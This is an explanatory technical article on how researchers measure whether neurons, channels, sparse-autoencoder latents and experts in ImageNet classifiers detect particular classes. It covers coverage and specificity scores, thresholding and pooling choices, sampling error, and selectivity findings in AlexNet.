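# Measuring whether the interpretable units of an ImageNet classifier map to particular classes: class coverage and specificity

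## Units, classes and the two things to measure

An ImageNet classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a score for each of 1,000 object classes, such as "killer whale", "limousine" or "quilt". Its prediction is the class with the highest score. The network computes these scores through layers of intermediate numbers, some of which are high mainly when one kind of object is in the picture. A few striking examples don't establish much, so researchers measure coverage (how many of the 1,000 classes have some internal component that detects them) and specificity (how exclusively each component responds to one class or one family of related classes).

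The classes come from an annual competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers chose 1,000 categories from WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, so that no category was an ancestor of another. The list therefore cannot contain both "killer whale" and "whale". It has stayed the same since 2012, and researchers usually call that version of the dataset ImageNet-1k. The dataset has 1,281,167 training images, between 732 and 1,300 per class, and every image has exactly one label.

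The validation set, which matters most for measurement, has 50,000 images, 50 for each class. According to ImageNet (2012), the organisers drew them at random from 150,000 newly collected photographs and removed any duplicates of training images. They withheld the labels of the other 100,000, so anyone who wants labelled photographs from outside the training set uses these 50,000. The 1,000 classes cover the world's objects unevenly, and 120 of them are breeds of dog.

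A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for one image. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, each filter produces a grid of responses called a channel. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes a vector for each. It also computes a vector for an extra "class token" that gathers information from the whole image, and researchers often use that vector. Many of the networks in this literature are not strictly classifiers. CLIP learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2 learned from images without labels. The measurement still works on them because it needs only activations and a set of labelled photographs.

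### What counts as a unit

A unit is any single component whose response to an image can be recorded. Neurons and channels are the oldest choice. The practice of naming them after objects goes back to *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015). The network in that study had been trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene, and crowd workers named the common theme in the 60 image segments that activated each unit most. Although the training labels named only scenes, 15 of the 256 units in the last convolutional stage detected buildings, while 115 detected no object. Later methods such as Network Dissection automated the labelling.

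The same researchers found that 15 of the 256 units detected dogs in a network with the same architecture trained on ImageNet's classes instead. Suppose one such unit fires on every dog image in the validation set and on nothing else. Of the 6,000 images it fires on, only 50 (0.8%) belong to any one breed. The unit is a perfect dog detector but is nearly useless for detecting beagles, so specificity has to allow for a stated group of classes as well as a single class.

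A polysemantic unit, by contrast, responds to things that have no obvious connection. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires for both cellphones and rulers. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so several features have to share each neuron. If that's right, one should re-express the activations in a larger set of units and look for classes there instead of in single neurons.

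A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to do this. It learns to rebuild another model's activations from a few active units, which researchers call latents, out of a large set. In the version that Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, use, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, z + b_d .$$

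Here $x$ is the activation vector of $d$ numbers for one image, and $z$ holds the responses of $m$ latents, where $m$ is much larger than $d$. The encoder subtracts a bias, multiplies by the matrix $W_e$ to get one number per latent, and adds a second bias. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK then keeps the $k$ largest responses and sets the rest to zero. The decoder adds up the columns of $W_d$, each weighted by its latent's response, to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training mainly reduces the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$.

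Earlier SAEs used a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' responses instead of a TopK step. The penalty pushed most responses to zero but also shrank the ones that should have stayed large. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) replaced the penalty with the TopK rule from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), which lets the researcher choose the number of active latents directly.

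That choice has a consequence for class scores that is easy to miss. Jacquier and colleagues' SAEs have 8,192 latents, with $k$ at 32, 64 or 128. At $k = 32$ the 50,000 validation images produce at most 1.6 million nonzero responses, or about 195 per latent on average. A class has only 50 images. So for a latent that fires on 195 images, at most about 26% can come from one class, however neatly it has learned that class. At $k = 128$ the average is 781 images and the ceiling about 6%. (Individual latents fire far more or far less often than the average, and one can also count only the strong responses.)

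Experts are a third kind of unit. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small sub-layers and blends their outputs differently for each input. In *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) the layer computes

$$a = \phi(G^{\top}x), \qquad y = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n W_n^{\top} x ,$$

where $W_n$ is the weight matrix of expert $n$ and $\phi$ converts the scores $G^{\top}x$ into non-negative coefficients that sum to one, many of them exactly zero. The coefficient $a_n$ serves as the expert's response to the image. The experimenters fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with such a layer and inspected random images on which an expert's coefficient was at least 0.5. With 32 experts, one of them handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. With 256, many experts seemed to handle a single class or one broader category.

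Simple counting predicts some of this. If one expert dominates on each image, 32 experts have to cover 1,000 classes, or about 31 each, and even 256 experts have to cover about four each. Polysemantic experts in the smaller layer may be due more to the shortage of experts than to how the layer learned.

The most general unit is a direction in activation space, which can be any vector $v$. Its response to an image is the dot product $v \cdot x$. A neuron is a direction that points along one axis. An SAE latent is a direction with a bias, and it stays active only if its response is among the $k$ largest. Random directions are a useful comparison. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck et al., 2025) scored 491,520 of them, the same number of SAE latents, and the 61,440 original dimensions of DINOv2's layers.

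A classifier's output layer also consists of directions, one per class, but training fitted each to its label, so finding class detectors there is expected. The interesting units are those that nobody assigned to a class.

### The unit-by-class table

For any type of unit, the measurements form a table with one row per unit and one column per class. Each cell shows how strongly, or how often, the unit responds to images of that class. For Jacquier and colleagues' SAEs, the table would have about 8.2 million cells, each based on 50 validation images.

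Let $r_{u,c}$ be the share of class $c$'s images on which unit $u$ fires. This is the unit's recall for the class. Its precision is the share of the images it fires on that belong to the class, and since all classes are the same size in the validation set, precision follows from the row alone:

$$p_{u,c} = \frac{r_{u,c}}{\sum_{c'} r_{u,c'}} .$$

Specificity is read along a row. The simplest version is the unit's largest precision over all classes, and a value of 1 means that the unit fires on one class only. Coverage is read down the columns. For each class one looks for the best unit, and class coverage is the share of classes whose best unit is good enough:

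$$\text{class coverage} = \frac{1}{|C|}\,\Big|\big\{c \in C : \max_u q(u,c) \ge \tau \big\}\Big| ,$$

where $C$ is the set of classes, $q$ is some score for how well unit $u$ detects class $c$, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher picks.

Neither class coverage nor specificity determines the other, as two made-up sets of three units show. Each class cell gives the share of that class's images on which the unit fires.

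| Set and unit | Killer whale | Grey whale | Limousine | Quilt | Largest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unit 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| A, unit 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| A, unit 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| B, unit 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| B, unit 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| B, unit 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% |

All three units in set A detect killer whales perfectly, so the set covers only one of the four classes. In set B, each class has a unit that fires on all of its images. If "good enough" means high recall, set B therefore covers all four classes, even though its units carry no information about which class is present.

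No one wants to call that success, so the usual fix is to make $q$ depend on precision too. If a detector needs at least 50% on both recall and precision, set B's coverage falls from four classes to none. Coverage and specificity are still separate measurements, though. A dictionary of 8,192 latents could contain one clean detector for each of the 1,000 classes and 7,192 latents that fire on arbitrary mixtures of classes. Its coverage would be complete, but about seven in eight of its latents would be unspecific.

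Some known faults of SAEs also leave recognisable patterns in the table. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists three. In feature splitting, one concept is divided among several latents. If three latents each fire on a different third of the quilt images and on nothing else, every row is perfectly specific, but no latent has a recall above about 33%. This is why a small set of units, as well as a single unit, can count as covering a class. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some cases that specialised latents respond to instead, so a "dog" row might be high for 119 breeds and empty for the 120th. In feature composition, concepts that tend to occur together merge into one latent, whose row is high for each of them.

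Other papers use "coverage" differently. Olson and colleagues define ontological coverage for a single latent. They take the classes on which the latent activates, find the smallest WordNet category that contains all of them, and compute the share of classes in that category to which the latent responds. A latent that responds to only one class scores 100%, so each unit in set A would have an ontological coverage of 100%, while the set's class coverage is 25%. Klotz and colleagues mention "concept coverage" among measures of how much steering, or manipulating a latent, changes a model's output. Russakovsky and colleagues use "coverage" to mean whether annotators have drawn a box around every instance of an object.

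### Why anyone measures this

One reason to measure how units map to classes is to check whether a decomposition has found meaningful parts. An SAE's training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few latents and does not refer to concepts such as whales or quilts. Klotz and colleagues argue that agreement with human concepts therefore needs explicit testing and cannot be inferred from the architecture or a low reconstruction error. Class labels are a convenient standard because they already exist, but a narrow one. A latent for striped texture may be meaningful and still respond to dozens of classes, so a low specificity score is only weak evidence that a unit is meaningless and is less informative than a high score.

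These measurements can also help in choosing between decompositions. Jacquier and colleagues tested whether adding a sparsity penalty improves a top-k SAE. For each latent, they found the class whose images activated it most often and calculated the share of all its activations that came from that class. On a vision transformer trained with labels, with $k = 32$, the penalty raised the average share from 0.244 to 0.384 without reducing reconstruction quality.

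*Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares dictionaries by treating each ImageNet class as a separate yes-or-no task. For each class, it uses 50 training images to pick the best one or five dictionary elements, then scores them on the validation images. It averages over classes, so a method could do well on this comparison and badly on one that averages over latents, or the reverse.

The most practical use is finding what to edit. The hope in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* is that when each expert has a narrow job, changing a few experts can correct a biased behaviour and leave everything else nearly untouched. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports an experiment with an SAE inserted after the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. Fixing one latent at a chosen value and decoding the result back into the model was enough to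 insert a concept into LLaVA's answers or suppress it.

Editing a particular class requires first finding its units. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) trains a linear classifier on the latents, selects those with the largest weights for a class, and then runs deletion tests. Low coverage means that the search will find no good candidate for many classes. Low specificity means that deleting a candidate may also damage other classes. For example, removing the expert that handles limousines may also impair the classification of alligators.

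## Building the table of units against classes

Building the unit-by-class table requires choosing which images to run through the classifier, how to reduce a unit's responses on one image to a single number, and what to record in each cell. Depending on these choices, the same unit can look like a detector for one class or for a mix of more than a hundred.

### Images and pooling

The training set has far more images per class than the validation set, so it gives much steadier estimates, but the network has already been fitted to those images. A unit in a late layer may respond to a training photograph partly because the network memorised its label, in which case the unit's recall will be lower on new photographs. An SAE trained on the same images has also been fitted to them. Held-out images are therefore safer for the final numbers, while training images are useful for earlier decisions,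 such as setting thresholds.

In *ClasSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) train an SAE that learns its own table of latents against classes from labelled training images. They then estimate a second table on held-out data and report that the two agree closely.

Pooling turns a channel's many responses to an image into one. Suppose a channel outputs a 7 × 7 grid, with 10 at the three positions that cover a small ladybird and 0 elsewhere. Its mean is about 0.6 and its maximum is 10. A second channel that responds with 1 to grass at all 49 positions has a mean and maximum of 1, so it ranks higher under mean pooling but lower under maximum pooling. In general, the mean favours features that fill the frame. The maximum picks up small objects, but it also gives a unit 49 chances per image to exceed a threshold by accident.

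Using the class token avoids the patch grid, but it can mislead in early layers. Olson and colleagues trained an SAE on the class token at every layer of DINOv2 and found little latent activity in early layers. They attribute this to the token carrying no information at that stage. An empty table for an early layer is therefore weak evidence about what the image patches encode.

With an SAE, the order of pooling and encoding also matters. Averaging the patch vectors and then encoding the result with $k = 32$ gives at most 32 active latents per image, while encoding each of 196 patches separately and taking each latent's maximum can give up to 6,272. *Beyond SAEs* pools after encoding. For one of its checks, it records each latent's mean activation on each of the 50,000 validation images.

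### What a cell holds

The most direct option is the unit's mean activation on the class. *SALVE* (2025) plots this for the latents of a vision transformer and finds strong class-specific structure. The mean reflects how strongly the unit responds, but it doesn't show how many images produced the response. For example, a unit that responds at 100 on one image and 0 on the other 49 has the same mean, 2, as a unit that responds at 2 on all 50.

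Means are also hard to compare between latents. If one doubles a latent's decoder column and halves its response, the reconstruction stays the same, so the raw size of a response has no fixed meaning. Stępień and colleagues make a related argument for counting which latents an image selects and ignoring how strongly they fire. Let $s_u(x)$ be 1 if latent $u$ is active on image $x$ and 0 otherwise. Their cell is then

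$$\bar A_{u,c} = \frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x \in X_c} \frac{s_u(x)}{\sum_{u'} s_{u'}(x)} ,$$

where $X_c$ is the set of class $c$'s images. (Training uses a smooth version of $s_u$.) If an image activates 40 latents, each gets 1/40 of that image's weight, and no single large activation can dominate.

The firing share $r_{u,c}$ from the previous section also discards response strength. Klotz and colleagues do this deliberately. If a latent's weak responses correspond to one concept and its strong responses to another, they regard the two concepts as insufficiently separated and want the score to be lower.

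A third kind of cell starts from the unit's strongest images and records what share of them belong to each class. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the share of the most frequent class as its measure of how monosemantic a latent is. An older version, from Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, weights each image by its activation relative to the unit's maximum:

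$$f_{u,c} = \frac{\sum_{x \in T_u \cap X_c} a_u(x)/a_u^{\max}}{\sum_{x \in T_u} a_u(x)/a_u^{\max}} ,$$

where $T_u$ holds at most 100 images, each with an activation of at least 70% of the maximum.

Cells of this kind contain almost no information about recall, since a unit whose top 100 images are all quilts may miss the other 1,200 quilts in the training set. On the validation set, even a perfect detector can get at most 50% of its top 100 images from one class, because each class has only 50 images. This limit didn't affect Rafegas and colleagues, who used about 1.2 million images.

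### When a unit counts as firing

Most of these cells need a rule for when a unit fires, and the choice of rule can change the results greatly. For example, a hypothetical unit might respond above zero to 280 of the 50,000 validation images: 48 killer whales, 44 grey whales, 20 great white sharks, 8 sea lions and one image from each of 160 other classes. Its top 100 images are 46 killer whales, 40 grey whales, 11 sharks and 3 sea lions, and its top 20 are all killer whales. Its 30 weakest positive responses are all to images from the 160 other classes.

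| Rule for responding to a class | Images counted | Classes | Killer whales among those images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero on at least one image | 280 | 164 | 17% |
| At least one image in the top 0.5% | 250 | 134 | 19% |
| At least one image in the top 100 | 100 | 4 | 46% |
| At least one image in the top 20 | 20 | 1 | 100% |
| Above zero on at least 10% of the class's images | 280 | 4 | 17% |
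| Above zero on at least 50% of the class's images | 280 | 2 | 17% |
| Above zero on at least 90% of the class's images | 280 | 1 | 17% |

The first rule is the most fragile because it depends on the number of images. If a unit fires on 2% of a class's images, the chance that it fires on at least one is 64% with 50 images and nearly 100% with 1,300. The unit's class count therefore grows with the dataset even though the unit hasn't changed. One stray image also affects measures built on the list of classes. If a whale latent fires on a single quilt, the smallest WordNet category containing all its classes becomes far broader than "whale". Olson and colleagues acknowledge that their ontological coverage measure may penalize latents too heavily when they are coherent apart from one class.

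Selecting a top quantile of images is a top-k rule with k proportional to the size of the dataset. Each class makes up 0.1% of the validation images, so a top 0.5% rule assigns at least five classes to every unit with enough nonzero responses.

Requiring a unit to activate on a minimum share of a class's images handles stray activations much better. But it ignores how strongly the unit activates, and the choice between 10% and 50% is a matter of taste. Reporting the number of classes at several minimum shares seems reasonable, because a unit that drops from four classes to two as the share rises differs from one that stays at four.

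Stępień and colleagues replace the per-unit rule with a fixed average number of classes per latent across the whole table, so a specialist might be assigned one class and a generalist twelve. They prove that for a fixed encoder the best solution keeps the largest cells of $\bar A$, which amounts to applying the same threshold to every latent and class. Rarely firing latents have small values in every cell, so this solution would leave them with no classes, although the researchers do not observe this in practice.

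Checking whether a response is above zero does not always show whether a unit is active. The top-k SAE in *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the $k$ responses with the largest absolute values, so an active latent can have a negative response, which this check would miss. For neurons without a ReLU, zero may not separate active from inactive responses.

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* sets each latent's threshold at its mean activation on the training images and applies it to test images. This removes few activations from sparse latents but many from dense ones. If a latent fires on 0.4% of images with strength 5, its mean over all images is 0.02, so almost every firing exceeds the threshold. If a unit responds to every image, with values spread evenly around 5, about half the images fall below the threshold.

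### What the strongest responses leave out

High thresholds make units look cleaner because they ignore most of a unit's activity. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) measures how much a label misses, using photographs in which annotators had outlined objects, parts and colours. For each unit, the researchers calculated the share of its activations within a chosen range that fell inside regions matching its label. They call this share activation coverage, which is unrelated to class coverage.

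They compared their method with two earlier ones that fit labels only to the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. Network Dissection labels a unit with a single concept, and Compositional Explanations uses a short logical formula that combines several. On 50 random units of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, the average activation coverage was 0.10 for Network Dissection and 0.12 for Compositional Explanations, so about nine in ten of these top activations fell outside the label.

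La Rosa and colleagues instead used a clustering algorithm to split each unit's nonzero activations into five ranges, and fitted a separate formula of up to three concepts to each range. Average coverage rose to 0.36. From the weakest range to the strongest, coverage was 0.54, 0.53, 0.39, 0.18 and 0.15.

Most of the gain came from weak activations, where labels often mean little because many are formulas such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey" that the method also produces for untrained networks. In a ResNet18 trained on scenes, 93% of the weakest ranges and 37% of the second-weakest had these default labels, compared with 1% of the middle ranges and none of the top two. If the ImageNet network is similar, the middle range's 0.39 is the more meaningful improvement. For the strongest activations, splitting the range changed little (0.15 against 0.12).

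The weaker activations still seem to affect the network's predictions. When the researchers masked one range of activations at a time, 11.6% to 13.8% of predictions changed for each of the four upper ranges, and 9.7% changed for the weakest. This comparison is rough because the ranges may not contain equal numbers of activations.

How polysemantic a unit looks also depends on the range of activations examined. Earlier work that used only the highest activations judged 31% of neurons to be polysemantic. When La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units across all five ranges, they put the figure at about 85%, though they warn that such judgements are subjective. One neuron's labels included a windmill, a closet and an amusement park at different activation strengths. It therefore helps to fill in a unit-by-class table at both a low and a high threshold. A top-k SAE removes many weak responses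 by design, but the remaining responses can still differ greatly in strength.

### Sampling error and the best of many units

A cell based on 50 images is a noisy estimate. If a unit fires on 40 of them, its measured recall is $\hat r = 0.8$. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% interval for proportions, is

$$\frac{\hat r + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96,\; n = 50,$$

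which gives about 0.67 to 0.89. With 1,300 images and the same recall, it would be about 0.78 to 0.82. An empty cell is uncertain as well: a unit that fires on none of a class's 50 images could still have a true recall of up to about 7%.

These intervals apply to a unit chosen in advance. Coverage uses the best of thousands of units for each class, and chance usually inflates the top score. Suppose 100 units all have a true recall of 0.7 for beagles, with independent errors. On 50 images, the highest measured recall among them will be about 0.85 on average. Real units respond to the same photographs, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is probably smaller, but the bias is always upward. Klotz and colleagues note that larger dictionaries inflate the best match by supplying more candidates, and they subtract the score of an untrained SAE to compensate.

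A more direct fix is to choose and measure units on separate images. For example, one can pick the best unit for each class on 25 validation images and measure it on the other 25. The second measurement has no upward bias because those images weren't used to choose the unit. It is less precise, however, since 20 out of 25 has an interval of about 0.61 to 0.91. Choosing on training images and scoring on all 50 validation images, as *Beyond SAEs* does in its class-by-class comparison, avoids that loss of precision. The threshold, the pooling method, the layer and anything else one tunes should also be chosen on images that aren't used for scoring.

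Specificity has a similar problem along the rows because it uses each unit's best class out of 1,000. A latent that fires on only one validation image has a precision of 100% for that image's class, and one that fires on two has at least 50% for its best class. Choosing the class on separate images also helps, as does requiring a minimum number of firings to score a unit.

### Units that never fire or nearly always fire

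A unit that never fires has a row of zeros, and its precision is undefined because the formula divides by zero. It cannot improve class coverage, but it can change an average over units. If 2,000 of 8,192 latents never fire and the others have an average precision of 0.40, counting the inactive ones as zero lowers the average to 0.30. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* gives such latents a score of zero and leaves them out of its averages. Excluding them is sensible as long as one also reports their number. Otherwise, an SAE with a few good latents and thousands of inactive ones looks better than it is.

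These units, which researchers often call dead, may still fire on other images. Stępień and colleagues count a latent as alive if it fires on at least one validation image. A latent that fires on one image in 100,000 has about a 61% chance of not firing on any validation image, but it would fire on about 13 training images. It's therefore worth checking the larger training set before discarding a unit.

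Units that fire on nearly everything cause the opposite problem. Like the units in set B of the earlier example, they have excellent recall for every class but almost no precision. Rafegas and colleagues found some neurons in ImageNet networks that activate for only a few images and others that activate for almost all. Under the above-zero rule, an almost always active unit with no class information looks the same as one with class information on top of a constant background response. Raising the threshold or comparing the unit's mean activations across classes can distinguish the two. If neither reveals any preference, the unit should stay in the table with a low specificity score, since removing it would raise the set's average without making any other unit more specific.

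## Scoring how specific a unit is to one class

A specificity score reduces a unit's 1,000 cells to one number. Researchers have proposed many such scores, and the same unit can look nearly perfect on one and poor on another. A made-up unit helps show why. Among the 50,000 validation images, it responds to 40 of the 50 limousines with strength 5, to 10 of the 50 images in each of eight other classes with strength 1, and not at all to the rest. It therefore fires on 120 images, 40 of them limousines.

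### Comparing mean activations

The class selectivity index compares the unit's mean activation on its best class, $\mu_A$, with its mean activation on all other images, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

$$\text{selectivity index} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}} .$$

Morcos and colleagues applied this index to image classifiers in 2018 and called it class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS). If responses are never negative, it ranges from 0, when the unit's mean response is the same for its best class as for everything else, to 1, when the unit responds to only one class. For the example unit, $\mu_A$ is 40 × 5 / 50 = 4 and $\mu_{\neg A}$ is 80 / 49,950, or about 0.0016, so the index is 0.999.

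The index is this high mainly because the unit does not activate on 991 classes, and those zeros lower the average that includes its 80 responses to other objects. If the unit responded to those 80 images at strength 5 as well, the index would still be 0.996. On a dataset with only the nine classes that activate it, the original unit would score about 0.90. This is a serious problem for SAE latents, which are zero on most images. A latent that fires equally strongly on 10 images from each of 20 classes has an index of 0.96, even though it is not specific to one class.

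Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) constructed two more cases in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. A unit that responds to a single image scores 1, the same as a unit that responds to every image of one class and to nothing else. A unit that activates strongly for every class, but slightly more for one, scores only 0.06, even though a threshold would separate that class perfectly.

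### Looking at the strongest images

Another score is precision, the share of a unit's top images that belong to the most common class among them. The example unit scores 1.00 on its top 40 images, 0.67 on its top 60 and 0.40 on its top 100.

Part of that decline occurs because each class has only 50 validation images. With 1,300 training images of limousines and the same firing rates, the unit would respond at strength 5 to 1,040 of them, and its precision would be 1.00 on both the top 60 and the top 100. Zhou and colleagues called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of its top 60 image segments shared a theme. With class labels in place of their human raters, the example unit is a detector on the training images but not on the validation images.

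Rafegas and colleagues count classes instead. Their index is

$$\gamma = \frac{N - M}{N - 1},$$

where $N$ is the number of top images and $M$ is the smallest number of classes that together account for a chosen share of the activation on those images. In their experiments the share was 100%, so $M$ was simply the number of classes present. The index is 1 if all the images belong to one class and 0 if they all belong to different classes. Under their rule that an image must reach 70% of the unit's maximum, only the 40 limousines remain for the example unit, and it scores 1. Without that rule, the top 100 images would probably include all nine classes, and the index would be 0.92.

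A weakness of this index is that it does not depend on how evenly the images are spread across classes. Suppose one neuron's top 100 images are 61 limousines and one image from each of 39 other classes, while another neuron's top 100 contain two or three images from each of 40 classes. Both score 0.61. Lowering the share of images that the classes must cover from 100% to 60% would separate them, because the limousine neuron would then need only one class and the other neuron about 20.

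Localist selectivity is an all-or-nothing standard that requires every image of a class to activate the unit more than any image from outside the class. The example unit fails because 10 limousine images produce no response while 80 images from other classes do. *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019) introduced a graded version called top-class selectivity, which is the share of the class's images that activate the unit more than any image from another class. The example unit scores 40/50, or 0.80. The 2020 paper calls the same quantity recall with perfect precision. A single mislabelled photograph at the top of the activation ranking can reduce this score to zero, so the 2020 paper also reports recall at 95% precision.

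### Counting every firing

If every response above zero counts, the example unit's precision is 40/120, or 0.33. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used this measure, a unit's precision for its most frequent class, to compare ways of training networks. Later papers call it semantic consistency. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* uses the same name but counts only the most strongly activated images, so the example unit could score 0.33 under the first definition and 1.00 under the second.

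Semantic consistency also depends heavily on how often a unit fires. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (Cui, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports semantic consistency for networks trained without labels on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Ordinary contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent two altered copies of a photograph similarly, scored 1.00%. The version by Wang and colleagues, which forbids negative activations, scored 14.93%. A new method that also learns to switch features off scored 36.14%.

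The 1.00% gives little information about class preference. Wang and colleagues observed that nearly all features in ordinary contrastive learning are nonzero on every image, so each scores about 1/100 whichever class it prefers. Cui and colleagues tracked individual features during training on CIFAR-100, another dataset with 100 classes. Features that fired more often tended to be less consistent, with a rank correlation between −0.79 and −0.95 at every checkpoint. Some of the improvement from 14.93% to 36.14% may therefore come from features firing less often.

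Precision depends only on the most common class. Label entropy takes all of them into account. If $p_c$ is the share of a unit's firings that come from class $c$, then

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c, \qquad \text{effective number of classes} = e^{H} .$$

The effective number is the number of equally common classes that would give the same entropy. For the example unit, limousines have a share of 1/3 and the eight other classes have 1/12 each, so $H$ is 2.02 and the effective number is 7.6. The effective number is below the actual count of nine because limousines are more common than the other classes. Weighting each firing by its strength would raise the limousines' share to 71% and lower the effective number to 3.3.

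Entropies are easier to read after this conversion. In the comparison by Cui and colleagues, one of three entropy scores was 3.28 for the non-negative method and 2.10 for the new one, which corresponds to roughly 27 and 8 effective classes out of 100. (This is approximate because those entropies are averages over many features.)

None of the scores based on firings alone shows how much of the class the unit misses. F1 does, because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

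$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{\text{firings} + \text{class size}} .$$

The example unit's F1 is 80/170, or 0.47. If only responses of at least 5 count as firing, its precision rises to 1.00, its recall stays at 0.80 and its F1 becomes 0.89.

### Ranking images, and the base rate

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image of the class activates the unit more than a randomly chosen image from outside it, with ties counting as half. For the example unit, 80% of limousine images activate it more than every image from outside the class, and the remaining 20% tie with almost all of those images, so its AUROC is about 0.90.

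A high AUROC is compatible with very low precision when the class is rare, and each ImageNet class makes up only 0.1% of the validation set. If a unit fires on a share $r$ of the class and a share $f$ of all other images, and the class makes up a share $\pi$ of the dataset, its precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)} .$$

Suppose a different unit fires on 80% of the images in a class and 0.1% of the other 49,950 images. It has 40 hits and about 50 false alarms, so its precision is only 0.44. If it fired on 1% of the other images, its precision would drop to 0.07, while its AUROC would barely change (from 0.900 to 0.895). To reach a precision of 0.90, it could fire on only about four of the other images.

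The base rate also makes precision hard to compare between datasets. With 100 classes instead of 1,000, the unit that fires on 80% of its class and 0.1% of everything else would have a precision of 0.89. A method that looks good on ImageNet-100 may look much worse on the full dataset even if its units' firing rates don't change.

Average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, is an alternative that also avoids a fixed threshold. It drops sharply when false alarms outnumber hits. The example unit scores 0.80.

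### Why the scores disagree

| Score for the example unit | Value | What has little or no effect on it |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity index | 0.999 | A modest number of false alarms |
| Rafegas index, with the 70% rule | 1.00 | Weak responses and missed images |
| Precision among the top 60 | 0.67 | Images outside the top 60 |
| Localist selectivity | Fails | How nearly the unit meets the standard |
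| Top-class selectivity | 0.80 | Everything ranked below the strongest outside image |
| Precision, or semantic consistency, over all firings | 0.33 | Response strength and missed images |
| Effective number of classes | 7.6 | Response strength and missed images |
| Recall | 0.80 | False alarms |
| F1 | 0.47 | Strength, once a response exceeds the threshold |
| AUROC | 0.90 | The rarity of the class |

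Most of the disagreement comes from the 80 weak responses to other classes. Precision over all firings counts a response of 1 the same as a response of 5. The Rafegas index with its 70% rule excludes the weak responses, and the selectivity index averages them with tens of thousands of zeros. It isn't obvious which treatment is right, and the answer depends partly on whether weak responses influence the classifier's output, which requires an intervention to test. La Rosa and colleagues' masking experiment suggests that one shouldn't simply dismiss weak responses.

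The 10 missed limousines cause the rest. They lower recall, F1 and AUROC but have no effect on precision or entropy. (They do lower $\mu_A$, but $\mu_{\neg A}$ is so small that the selectivity index hardly changes.)

For a single unit at a fixed threshold, the class with the most images above the threshold has the highest precision, recall and F1, because every validation class has 50 images. The choice among these three scores matters when comparing units or setting a cutoff for calling a unit a detector. The selectivity index can be highest for a different class, because a few very strong responses can raise a class's mean.

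### The search for object detectors in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues showed how far the scores diverge on real neurons. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, a convolutional classifier from 2012, and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They recorded about 90% of the units in conv5, the last convolutional layer, and roughly 60% of those in fc6 and fc7, the two fully connected layers after it.

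For each unit they computed localist selectivity, precision among the top 60 images, the selectivity index, recall at 100% and 95% precision, and maximum informedness. Informedness is recall minus the share of other classes' images above the threshold, and the maximum is its largest value across all classes and thresholds. They used correctly classified images, most of them probably from the network's training set, which should if anything make the units look more selective.

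The layer averages come from the 2019 paper, which calculated precision over the top 100 images. It also calculated the selectivity index for each unit's second-best class.

| Layer | Units | Mean precision, top 100 | Mean selectivity index | Mean index, second-best class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 233 | 9.6% | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| fc6 | 2,738 | 12.1% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| fc7 | 2,239 | 15.4% | 0.85 | 0.83 |

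Mean top-class selectivity was below 0.25% in all three layers. Neurons in fc7 had an average selectivity index of 0.85, but they scored almost as high on average for their second-best class, so the high index doesn't show that a typical neuron is specific to one class. One fc7 neuron had an index of 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans, at 14%.

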